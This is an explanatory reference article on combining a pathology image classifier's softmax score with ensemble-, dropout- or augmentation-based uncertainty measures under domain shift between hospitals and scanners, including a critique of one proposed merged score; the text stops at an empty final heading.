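# Combining a classifier's softmax score with an uncertainty measure under domain shift

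## Softmax scores and what changes at a new hospital

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In digital pathology, a scanner photographs a glass slide of tissue at high magnification. The resulting whole-slide image is far too large for most networks to process in one piece, so software cuts it into small tiles called patches. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals to separate patches containing breast cancer metastases from patches of healthy tissue. They then ran it unchanged on patches from 114 slides at a Swedish hospital, where another laboratory had stained the tissue and a partly different set of scanners had photographed it.

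This kind of difference between the training data and the data met in use is called domain shift. Here it lowered ROC-AUC, a measure of how well the network ranks tumour above healthy tissue, only slightly, from 0.975 on Dutch patches to 0.968 on Swedish ones. Other moves between hospitals have reduced performance much more, and some of the harm does not show up in ROC-AUC at all. Following a patch through the last steps of the classifier shows why.

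### From logits to a label

The final layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With logit *a* for tumour and logit *b* for healthy tissue, the softmax score for tumour is

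s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

For example, a patch might have logits of 2.0 for tumour and 0.5 for healthy tissue. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so s = 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82, and the score for healthy tissue is 0.18. The second form of the formula shows that only the difference between the logits matters, here 1.5. If some change in the images lowered that difference by 2, the same patch would score 0.38.

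To turn a score into a label, someone has to choose a threshold, usually using data from the hospital that supplied the training slides (the source hospital). The same threshold then applies wherever people use the model (the target hospital). The patch above counts as tumour at a threshold of 0.5 but as healthy at 0.9. Lower thresholds catch more tumours and produce more false alarms.

Training pushes softmax scores towards matching actual probabilities, so that 0.82 would mean an 82% chance of tumour, but only on the training data. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that match on any other data.

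### What ROC-AUC leaves out

Accuracy at a threshold is the share of patches the classifier labels correctly using that threshold. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. (The name comes from an equivalent definition, the area under the curve that plots the share of tumour patches caught against the share of healthy patches falsely flagged, across all thresholds.) Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of patches with scores near 0.8 contain tumour.

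These can diverge completely. The five patches below are an example invented for this reference, in which the target hospital's scanner halves every score.

| Patch | True class | Score, source hospital | Score, target hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tumour | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | tumour | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | healthy | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| D | tumour | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| E | healthy | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The tumour patch has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a tumour patch and a healthy one (the exception is D against C), so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. It is the same at both hospitals because halving all the scores does not change their order. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 falls from four correct labels out of five at the source hospital to two out of five at the target hospital, where no score reaches 0.5 and all three tumour patches are labelled healthy. Calibration also worsens,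 as the average score drops from 0.64, which is close to the true tumour share of 0.60, to 0.32.

Yet the network still separates the patches as well as it did before. Setting the threshold to 0.25 at the target hospital restores accuracy to four out of five, but someone has to know to set it there.

### What differs between hospitals

Much of the difference between hospitals arises before a slide reaches the scanner. Laboratories preserve tissue by different protocols, cut it to different thicknesses and stain it by different recipes, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Scanners then add differences in colour response, resolution, compression and image processing. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these, along with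 batch effects in the reagents. The variation can be visible to the naked eye even within one dataset. In *Camelyon*, the Dutch collection behind the opening example, tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen (*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, 2026). Training on both hospitals may be one reason the move to Sweden did so little harm.

All of this changes how the tissue looks in the image but not the tissue itself, and is often called acquisition shift. Patients also differ between hospitals. Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, tested a model trained on slides from five Dutch centres on the same type of lymph node at Linköping in Sweden. The slide-level AUC was 0.969 on Dutch test slides and 0.929 on Swedish ones, a drop that was not statistically significant on a test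 set of that size. The drop disappeared when they left out lobular carcinoma, a less common subtype that infiltrates tissue in a less obvious pattern, with AUCs of 0.976 on the Dutch slides and 0.992 on the Swedish ones. Lobular cases made up about a third of the Swedish test slides and about 12% of the Dutch ones, so the apparent hospital effect was probably due in large part to which patients were in the sample. The patches in the opening example fit this explanation, since ROC-AUC within the Swedish data was 0.982 for the common ductal subtype and 0.899 for the lobular one.

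A change in surgical procedure hurt the model's performance more than the change of country. Jarkman and colleagues also ran the model on nodes from axillary dissection, an operation that removes as many nodes as possible from the armpit and often follows earlier surgery. On 259 slides without tumour, it produced 9,088 false detections, about 35 per slide. Some were in areas of fat necrosis and foreign-body reactions left by previous operations.

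Finally, the share of positives varies between hospitals (prevalence shift), and this upsets calibration even if tumour and healthy patches each look the same as before. Suppose a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, is well calibrated at a source hospital where half the patches contain tumour. At a target hospital where only 10% of patches contain tumour and each class looks the same as at the source, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9. The same 0.8 now corresponds to a probability of about 31%, although the ranking of patches is again unchanged. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

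### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Hospitals usually differ in several of these respects at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a given loss. Thiringer and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices, so tissue, stain and patients stayed fixed. They tested 14 networks, 13 of them pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn from big slide collections, mostly without diagnostic labels. Foundation models turn each patch into a list of numbers, called its features, which a small classifier can use as input. ROC-AUC stayed largely similar across scanners, but the scores shifted systematically, so the same slide could be positive on one device and negative on another. Agreement between the labels from the five scanners, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is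 the agreement expected by chance), ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and task. The two models whose features varied least across scanners were not among the best at the diagnostic tasks.

That is close to the pattern of the five invented patches, and it has a plausible mechanism. With staining held fixed, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that one foundation model's features formed a cloud of much the same shape for every scanner, shifted by what looked like a nearly constant offset. If the classifier on top is linear, a constant offset in the features adds a constant to each logit, and the order of the scores does not change. This last step is an inference, not a finding of that paper.

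Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured how much such a displacement lowers performance at a fixed threshold. They trained small networks to imitate a foundation model and recognise dividing cells in breast cancer, using images from three scanners and holding one scanner out of training each time. For one network design, imitation raised ROC-AUC on the unseen scanner from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the foundation model. F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found, changed little, by between −0.007 and +0.013. On one scanner, a network labelled 21% of the cells as dividing when 35% were. Adding a constant to its logits, fitted separately for each scanner, raised average F1 by 0.037.

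The ranking has held up so far, but it does not always. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained classifiers for white blood cells on images from one source and tested them on images from three others. F1 averaged over the cell types fell by 34 to 72%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the confidence of the predictions and their actual accuracy, grew from 0.004 to 0.35 because the classifiers were overconfident. This makes it harder to find mistakes by looking for middling softmax scores. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), a classifier that recognises how a laboratory preserved its tissue had an ROC-AUC of 0.88 on an outside collection scanned on a familiar make of device, but 0.72 on slides from two other makers' scanners. The lower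 ROC-AUC means the ranking itself was worse, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks on radiology images from one group of scanners and tested them on images from another. ROC-AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT, where acquisition is more standardised. The largest drop was in tumour detection on prostate MRI, where a network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about chance level, when tested on other manufacturers' scans. Training on the other manufacturers' scans and testing on Siemens reduced ROC-AUC by only 0.035.

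Foundation models pick up differences between hospitals, including but not limited to their scanners. For each patch, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took the 50 nearest neighbours in feature space and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its medical centre. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using features from another model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Errors in cancer type were linked to the medical centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading neighbour came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in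 *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the comparison to 20 models. None was fully robust, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), though models trained on more data tended to do better.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found a milder effect. It compared prostate cancer grades for the same slides on three scanners and reported weighted kappas between 0.87 and 0.96, with most slides receiving identical grades. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.4 to 0.85 above, but they suggest that the damage depends heavily on the task and the model.

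### Two uses for a second number

Besides s, one can compute an uncertainty measure u, which is meant to be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. It usually comes from comparing several predictions for the same image. These can come from several networks (deep ensembles), from one network run several times with random units switched off (MC dropout), or from altered copies of the image (test-time augmentation).

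Suppose a patch at the target hospital has s = 0.45 and a high u. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels it healthy. One could relabel the patch by combining s and u into a single score and comparing that with a threshold, which might change the label to tumour. Or one could abstain, which means leaving the label as it is but not relying on it, and sending the patch to a pathologist. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tested a merged score. They did not test abstention, only the step it depends on, which is how well u identifies wrong predictions. They left the question of what to do with the predictions u flags to future work. *Benefits of spatial uncertainty aggregation for segmentation in digital pathology* makes much the same distinction between identifying uncertain cases for manual review and using uncertainty inside the system without a physician.

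Abstention only requires that wrong predictions tend to have higher u than right ones, whichever way they are wrong. Relabelling has a stronger requirement, which is that u must provide information about the true class beyond what s provides. Abstention takes up a pathologist's time, while relabelling takes none but can turn a correct label into a wrong one without anybody noticing.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues proposed a merged score to relabel images. The question is whether this kind of score labels images from a new hospital more accurately than the softmax score s alone, or at least stays accurate over a wider range of thresholds. Another question is whether the uncertainty measure u would be more useful for deciding which predictions to send to a pathologist.

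## How the uncertainty measures are computed

A trained classifier normally gives the same patch the same softmax score every time. Deep ensembles, MC dropout and test-time augmentation (TTA) get several different predictions by varying the model or its input.

### Getting several predictions for one image

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network design several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. The networks tend to give similar scores to patches like those in the training set, but their scores can diverge on less familiar ones. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained five networks, the usual number in digital pathology.

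An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction, unless the networks share most of their computation. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, timed each step for ten whole-slide images. Finding the tissue and cutting patches took 107 seconds per slide, computing features with one foundation model took 46 seconds, and the small classifier on top took 0.008 seconds. Five such classifiers using the same features would therefore add only a few hundredths of a second. Using five different foundation models raised the total from 153 to 345 seconds. Building either kind of ensemble requires the training data, so a hospital can't make one from a finished commercial product.

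MC dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are active after training, but MC dropout keeps switching off random units and repeats the prediction many times. The Bayesian justification is that, under certain assumptions, these repeated passes approximate the predictions of many plausible sets of weights.

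Pocevičiūtė and colleagues put one dropout layer just before the logits, switched off each unit there with probability 0.5, and made 50 passes. Everything before the last layer is the same in every pass, so software could compute it once and repeat only the final step. The method therefore needs very little extra computation, but all 50 predictions share any errors from the earlier layers. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift*, instead put dropout after every block of layers, with probability 0.3, and made 10 passes. This varies more of the network, but most of the computation must run ten times. Both versions need access to the inside of the network, so neither works with a locked commercial model.

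TTA runs the same network on altered copies of the image. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues made 50 copies of each patch, using random flips, rotations, changes in scale, colour, brightness and contrast, and some noise and blur. If small changes in colour affect the score a lot, the prediction is vulnerable to differences in stain or scanner between hospitals. However, they had used the same alterations in training, which teaches a network to give the copies similar scores and so reduces the variation that TTA relies on.

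TTA requires one full pass per copy and no extra training. It is the only one of these methods that can work on a locked commercial model, which is why Pocevičiūtė and colleagues were particularly interested in it. In practice, the product has to accept altered images and return a score, though if it returns only a label, the user can still count how many copies are classified as tumour, which is a cruder measure. If the product accepts only whole slides, someone has to alter and process the entire slide for each prediction.

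### Turning the predictions into one number

Call the tumour scores from the *T* predictions s₁ to s_T and their mean *m*. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared four ways of computing u from them. The sample variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = (1/T) × Σ (sᵢ − m)²

It is 0 when all the predictions are equal and at most 0.25, when half are 0 and half are 1. (Some software divides by T − 1 instead of T, which does not change the ranking of patches for a fixed number of predictions.)

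Entropy measures how evenly a probability is spread over the classes. For two classes, the entropy of the mean prediction is

H(m) = −m ln(m) − (1 − m) ln(1 − m).

This is 0 if *m* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, at 0.5. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = H(m) − (1/T) × Σ H(sᵢ)

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from H(m) leaves the mutual information, which is the part of the entropy that comes from differences between the predictions. Researchers often call H(m) the total uncertainty, the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data), and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge in the model). The subtraction is valid for any set of predictions, and Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that the result is zero exactly when all the predictions are the same.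 The names are less reliable, because middling scores from every network at a new hospital might mean that the tissue is truly ambiguous or that all the networks handle the new stain badly.

The last measure, which Pocevičiūtė and colleagues introduced, is the sample mean uncertainty:

u = 1 − 2(m − 0.5)²

The uncertainty u is highest when the mean score m is 0.5. Its stated range is 0 to 1, but (m − 0.5)² is never more than 0.25, so u runs from 0.5 to 1. Replacing the factor of 2 in the formula with 4 would give the stated range.

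Two invented sets of five predictions show how the measures differ. In the first, all the scores are close to 0.5 (0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52). In the second, they are split (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9).

| Measure | All near 0.5 | Split between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, m | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sample variance | 0.0002 | 0.154 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| Mutual information | 0.0004 | 0.355 |
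| Sample mean uncertainty | 1.000 | 0.987 |

Variance and mutual information are hundreds of times higher for the split set, while entropy and sample mean uncertainty are slightly higher for the set in which the predictions nearly coincide. Variance or mutual information is therefore the better choice for finding patches on which the networks disagree. It isn't obvious which measure is better for finding errors, since a patch that every network scores at 0.5 is about as likely to be misclassified as not.

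None of the four measures helps when all the predictions are wrong in the same way. If five networks each give a tumour patch a score of 0.02, the variance and mutual information are zero, the entropy is only 0.10, and the sample mean uncertainty is 0.54, close to its minimum. Domain shift could plausibly produce such errors, because the networks were all trained on data from the same source hospital.

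### Why entropy and sample mean uncertainty rank patches identically

With two classes, both measures depend only on d = |m − 0.5|, the distance of the mean score m from 0.5.

1. Since u = 1 − 2d², u falls as d grows.
2. H(m) is the same at 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, and its slope, ln((1 − m)/m), is negative above 0.5, so H(m) also falls as d grows.

A patch is therefore more uncertain by both measures the closer its mean score is to 0.5. The larger of the two class scores, often called the confidence, equals 0.5 + d, so it ranks patches by uncertainty in the same order. Mehrtens and colleagues note that confidence and entropy order predictions the same way in the two-class case. With three or more classes, the orderings can differ. For example, scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence but different entropies.

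ROC-AUC here measures how well u separates wrong predictions from right ones. It depends only on the ranking, so the two measures must have the same ROC-AUC. In the 2022 study, their values match to three decimals on the Dutch patches but differ on the Swedish patches. For deep ensembles at a classification threshold of 0.5, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues report 0.791 on the Swedish patches for the sample mean uncertainty and 0.766 for entropy. One set of predictions can't produce both figures, so at least one of them probably comes from different predictions or a computational mistake. This undermines their finding that the sample mean uncertainty kept working under domain shift while entropy did not.

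The proof covers only rankings by u alone. A formula that combines u with s uses the actual values of u, not just their order, so the two measures can give different results. The range of 0.5 to 1 also matters in such a formula.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues were also somewhat surprised that a measure based on the mean did as well as one that takes the variance into account. Some algebra, which is this reference's own, makes it less surprising. The sample mean uncertainty can be rewritten as

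u = 0.5 + 2m(1 − m),

and m(1 − m) is equal to the average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) plus the sample variance. In the split set above, m(1 − m) is 0.244, of which 0.154 is variance and 0.090 comes from the individual scores. So the sample mean uncertainty already contains the variance, along with a term for how close each individual score is to 0.5.

### Distance from the training data

All these measures use softmax scores, which can be extreme for images unlike anything in the training set. When the last layer is linear, the score becomes more extreme as a patch's features move further from the boundary between the classes, even if no training patches are nearby. Another family of measures therefore uses the features directly.

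The simplest is the distance from the new patch's features to those of the nearest training patches. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account that some features vary more than others:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the patch's list of features, μ is the average over the training patches (or over one class), and Σ is their covariance matrix. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between z and the average. Density measures fit a probability distribution to the training features and treat a low density at z as high uncertainty. All of these measures need one pass per patch and stored information about the training set. They work with a locked product only if it exposes its features. A hospital could compute features with a separate foundation model instead, but the distance would then measure how unusual the image is rather than how the product processes it.

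Some networks are designed to account for an input's distance from the training data. One, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much its layers can distort distances between inputs, and ends in a layer whose variance grows away from the training data. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) found that a distance-aware method outperformed MC dropout and deep ensembles on clinical pathology images, though accuracy and calibration fell on novel samples for every method. Tchokponhoue and colleagues report less encouraging results for SNGP as a classifier. It had the second-highest F1 in prostate cancer grading, at 74.4%, but reached only 69.1% on CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, where the other methods scored between 77% and 81%.

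Using distance to find errors at a new hospital also has a more basic problem. If a scanner shifts the features of every patch by about the same amount, as seemed to happen with one foundation model, most patches will be further from the training data, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. Distance would then be good at detecting a new scanner but possibly poor at identifying which predictions to distrust.

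### Which measures flag errors at other hospitals

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) published the first of the main pathology benchmarks in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* They trained networks on slides from six hospitals to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. One test set came from two of those hospitals and another from a hospital outside the training data. A third, from yet another hospital, contained lymph nodes with colon cancer metastases. They compared a single network, a deep ensemble of five, MC dropout with 50 passes, and mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Their uncertainty measure was based on the confidence, so with two classes it ranks patches exactly as the sample mean uncertainty does.

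| ROC-AUC for detecting errors | Familiar hospitals | New hospital | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.826 | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| MC dropout | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| Mixup | 0.791 | 0.809 | 0.715 |

The ensemble had its largest advantage over a single network, 0.046, at the new hospital. Accuracy there was 94.3% for both, so the ensemble was better at identifying which predictions were wrong but didn't make fewer mistakes. On the colon slides its advantage shrank to 0.019. The smaller differences may not mean much, because Thagaard and colleagues give no margins of error and each method is tested on its own errors, not a common set.

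They also tested whether the measures could flag squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer absent from the training data. Mixup was the best at separating these tumour regions from familiar tissue, with a ROC-AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.732 for the ensemble, 0.641 for the single network and 0.598 for MC dropout. Yet it was the worst of the four at finding errors on the colon slides. Detecting unfamiliar tissue is a different task from detecting errors, because a network can label unfamiliar tissue correctly, as the single network did on the squamous slides with an accuracy of 89.3%.

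In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) proposed a network that splits into several output branches, so one pass gives several predictions. They trained it on breast cancer metastases and normal lymph nodes, then used uncertainty to detect unfamiliar tissue from lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system itself. The ten-branch network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.883 for MC dropout, 0.868 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.842 for a single network. The intervals around these figures overlap, with 0.863 to 0.965 for the branched network and 0.775 to 0.913 for the single one.

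Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, compared several established methods on the same kind of task in breast and prostate tissue. One case was bowel tissue, which can end up in prostate biopsies because the organs are close together. Detecting bowel tissue is useful, but its presence doesn't change whether the prostate tissue contains cancer. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a measure will find wrong diagnoses at another hospital.

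The study by Mehrtens and colleagues is closer to that question. They used 50 annotated slides from CAMELYON17, which come from five hospitals and three makes of scanner, and split them in two ways. In the weaker shift, the test hospitals were new but their make of scanner was in the training data. In the stronger shift, the make of scanner was also new. To measure how well uncertainty finds errors, they removed the most uncertain patches first and tracked the balanced accuracy of the remaining patches (the average of the accuracies on tumour and on healthy patches). The area under the resulting curve is higher when the classifier is accurate and when its errors are removed early. The figures below are averages over five training runs, tested only on hospitals outside the training data.

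| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | New hospitals, familiar make of scanner | New hospitals, new makes of scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 0.935 | 0.964 |
| MC dropout (10 passes) | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| TTA (10 copies) | 0.931 | 0.961 |

With a familiar make of scanner, the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs, and the ensemble was no better than a single network. With new scanners, all three methods were ahead by about 0.02. Part of the ensemble's gain there may come from better labels rather than better error detection, because its median balanced accuracy over the slides was also higher (0.794 against 0.740).

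Results varied more between hospitals than between methods. In the stronger shift, a single network scored 0.893 at one test hospital and 0.954 at the other, whose slides contained unusually large areas of tumour. Large tumours give many patches that are easy to classify, while the most uncertain patches often lay at tumour borders. At the harder hospital, the ensemble reached 0.932 but TTA only 0.897. When Mehrtens and colleagues left out each of the five hospitals in turn, the ranking of the methods kept changing, and one method came first for one hospital and last for another. They recommended ensembles as the most consistent option but acknowledged that no method was best throughout.

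They also compared measures computed from the same predictions. In the stronger shift, confidence was at least as good as variance for every method, at both new hospitals and at the familiar ones. The differences were usually under 0.01, but for TTA at the harder hospital, confidence scored 0.897 and variance 0.877. This favours measures that depend on the mean, such as entropy and sample mean uncertainty. It also fits the algebra above, since variance doesn't depend on how close the individual scores are to 0.5.

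Their stronger shift has become a common test. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) both use it, and both still train deep ensembles, among other methods.

### An ensemble of foundation models

Tchokponhoue and colleagues applied ensembles to foundation models and whole slides. Their system, DICE, combines five different pathology foundation models, which stay fixed. Each has its own small classifier, which weights the patches of a slide and gives one prediction for the whole slide. The five classifiers are trained together to match both the correct labels and each other's predictions, a technique called deep mutual learning. DICE then averages the five predictions and uses the entropy of the mean as u.

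The networks are trained to agree, even though their disagreement is meant to reveal uncertainty. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that, for any slide, the mutual information is at most (K − 1)/K² times the mutual-learning penalty, where K is the number of models. With five models the factor is 0.16. Training therefore pushes the mutual information down, but only on the training slides. On a slide from elsewhere the penalty may be large again, which allows the models to disagree. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that making the models agree too closely can harm the uncertainty estimates.

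To test domain shift, they trained on CAMELYON16, the earlier Dutch collection, and tested on CAMELYON17, then did the reverse. They measured how well entropy separated wrong from right predictions with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher entropy than a random right one, minus the chance that it has lower entropy. The best result going from CAMELYON16 to CAMELYON17 was 0.66, from a version of DICE without an additional penalty that aligns the models' internal representations. This equals a ROC-AUC of 0.83 (this reference's conversion), close to the 0.823 of Thagaard's ensemble at a new hospital, though one figure is for slides and the other for patches. In both directions, the DICE variants separated wrong from right predictions better than MC dropout and ordinary deep ensembles did.

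The same version had a delta of only 0.40, or a ROC-AUC of 0.70, when trained and tested within CAMELYON17. So a change of cohort doesn't necessarily make errors harder to find. The additional errors it causes may be ones where the averaged prediction is close to 0.5.

This domain shift was fairly mild, however, because the two hospitals in CAMELYON16 are among the five in CAMELYON17. Only some of the test hospitals are new to a model trained on CAMELYON16 and tested on CAMELYON17, and none are new when the datasets are swapped.

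The comparison also doesn't show that mutual learning caused the improvement, because DICE used five foundation models while the MC dropout and deep ensemble baselines each used one. Tchokponhoue and colleagues built the natural control, an average of five classifiers trained separately on the same five foundation models, but left it out of the uncertainty tests. On CAMELYON17, DICE's better uncertainty estimates did not come with better labels. The average had an F1 of 78.9%, compared with 77.2% for the full version of DICE, 79.3% for DICE without the additional penalty, and 80.6% for the best single foundation model.

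## A formula that merges the two numbers into one score

The merged score that Pocevičiūtė and colleagues propose is

f(u, s) = ((u/P)^y + s^y)^(1/y),

and a patch counts as tumour if f is above a threshold *t*. The softmax score s comes from one network. The uncertainty measure u comes from several predictions for the same patch, for example from an ensemble of five networks.

P puts u on a scale similar to that of s. Without P, the effect of u on the combined score would depend arbitrarily on the range of the chosen measure. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues set P to the 99th percentile of u in the data, the value that only 1% of patches exceed. Using a percentile instead of the maximum prevents one extreme patch from setting the scale for the rest.

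The exponent y controls how the two numbers combine. Both the preprint and the journal version give "t = 10" for all experiments, but this must be a misprint for y = 10. The preceding sentence calls the boundary circular "for t = 2", but the boundary is circular when y = 2. A threshold t of 10 would also make almost every patch negative, because f rarely goes much above 1.

### Positive if either number is high

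Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the tenth power makes the smaller one negligible next to the larger. For a patch with s = 0.3 and u/P = 0.92, the tenth powers are 0.000006 and 0.434. Their sum is still 0.434, and its tenth root is 0.92, so the softmax score has no visible effect on the result.

f is noticeably larger than both numbers only when they are close together. For example, if both are 0.8, f is 0.86. f always lies between the larger number and 2^(1/y) times that number, which is 1.07 times for y = 10. The rule is therefore close to "call it tumour if either s or u/P is above the threshold". Document-search systems have used nearly the same formula since the 1980s as a soft version of "or".

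Each patch can be plotted as a point with s on the horizontal axis and u/P on the vertical axis. An ordinary softmax threshold is a vertical line, and patches to its right count as tumour. The merged rule replaces the line with a curve that meets both axes at *t*, and patches outside the curve count as tumour. The curve is a straight diagonal when y = 1, a quarter circle when y = 2, and a square with a slightly rounded corner when y = 10. Unlike a softmax threshold, the merged rule counts a patch as tumour whenever u/P is above *t*, even if s is close to 0.

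### Why uncertainty counts towards tumour

None of the four uncertainty measures indicates which class is more likely, since swapping the tumour and healthy scores leaves them all unchanged. Yet the formula always counts uncertainty as evidence for tumour, and the two versions of the paper explain this differently.

In the preprint, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues say they want to reduce the number of false negatives (tumour patches labelled healthy) by taking negative predictions with higher uncertainty and "simply changing their prediction to positive". They omit this statement from the journal version and say instead that the formula was inspired by a pattern in a scatter plot of the Dutch test patches, where a low softmax score combined with high entropy was more common among tumour patches than among healthy ones.

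Since f is never smaller than s, the merged rule labels positive every patch that s alone would at the same threshold, and usually some more. It can therefore find missed tumours but can't remove false alarms. For example, a healthy patch with s = 0.85 stays positive at a threshold of 0.8, however high its uncertainty u is. The merged score can be more accurate than the softmax score only if it finds more additional tumour patches than it adds false alarms, or if it uses a different threshold.

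Whether that trade is favourable depends on how common tumour is. The Dutch and Swedish test sets each contained equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches. Suppose that 4% of tumour patches and 1% of healthy patches have a low score and high uncertainty (the figures and calculation are this reference's own). In a balanced set, 80% of such patches are tumour, so relabelling them as tumour is a good idea. If only 5% of the tissue is tumour, the share falls to 17%, and relabelling adds nearly five false alarms for each tumour patch it finds. Accuracy would fall, but relabelling might still be worthwhile if a missed metastasis is much worse than a false alarm.

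Kabir, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) also aim to reduce the number of tumour pixels that their model misses. In *A Bayesian deep segmentation framework for glioblastoma tumor segmentation using follow-up MRIs*, they set a separate threshold for each brain scan, based on the mean and variance of the background pixels. They run the model several times and assign a class to a pixel if its mean score exceeds the threshold. A pixel can therefore be labelled as tumour only if its mean score for a tumour class is high enough, whereas uncertainty alone is enough in the formula of Pocevičiūtė and colleagues.

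### What happens when all the networks agree

The formula is easiest to understand when all five networks give a patch the same score s, so the ensemble adds no information. The mean score is then also s, and the sample mean uncertainty is u = 1 − 2(s − 0.5)². With P = 1 and y = 10, the merged score depends only on s. The table and the rest of the analysis of this case are this reference's own calculation.

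| Softmax score, s | Uncertainty, u | Merged score, f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The merged score rises until s = 0.5, falls to about 0.866 near s = 0.82, and then rises again, so it doesn't rank patches in order of s. A patch that every network scores at 0.8 ranks below one that every network scores at 0.3, even though 0.8 indicates a much higher probability of tumour. A patch that every network scores at 0.5, which favours neither class, gets the same merged score as one that every network scores at 1.

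At a threshold of 0.9 on f, the rule labels patches with softmax scores between about 0.28 and 0.74 as tumour, those between 0.74 and 0.89 as healthy, and those above 0.89 as tumour again. It's hard to think of a clinical reason for this. It need not lower ROC-AUC by much, though, because a well-trained classifier gives most patches scores close to 0 or 1, where f ranks patches in the same order as the softmax score.

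Real ensembles never agree perfectly, but uncertainty often follows the same arch. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, a 2026 paper on predicting lung inflammation after radiotherapy, estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in two groups of patients. Both kinds of uncertainty were highest when the predicted probability was near 0.5 and fell as it approached 0 or 1.

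### A relabelled threshold axis

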